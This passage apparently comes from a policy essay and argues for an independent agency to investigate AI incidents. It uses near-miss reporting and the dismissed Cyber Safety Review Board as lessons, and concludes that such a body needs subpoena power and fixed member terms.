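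The main argument against a new agency is that there may be too few serious AI incidents to keep it busy, and it would have to recruit from the same small pool of people as assessors do. The agency could start with a dozen people and bring in specialists for each case. It could also study near misses, as NASA does with pilots' reports, and let employees report mistakes confidentially.

A weak investigative body for AI could be worse than none if it seemed independent but wasn't. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacks, but gave it no power to demand evidence. In January 2025, a new administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American phone companies. An AI investigator would need subpoena power and fixed terms for its members, both written into law.
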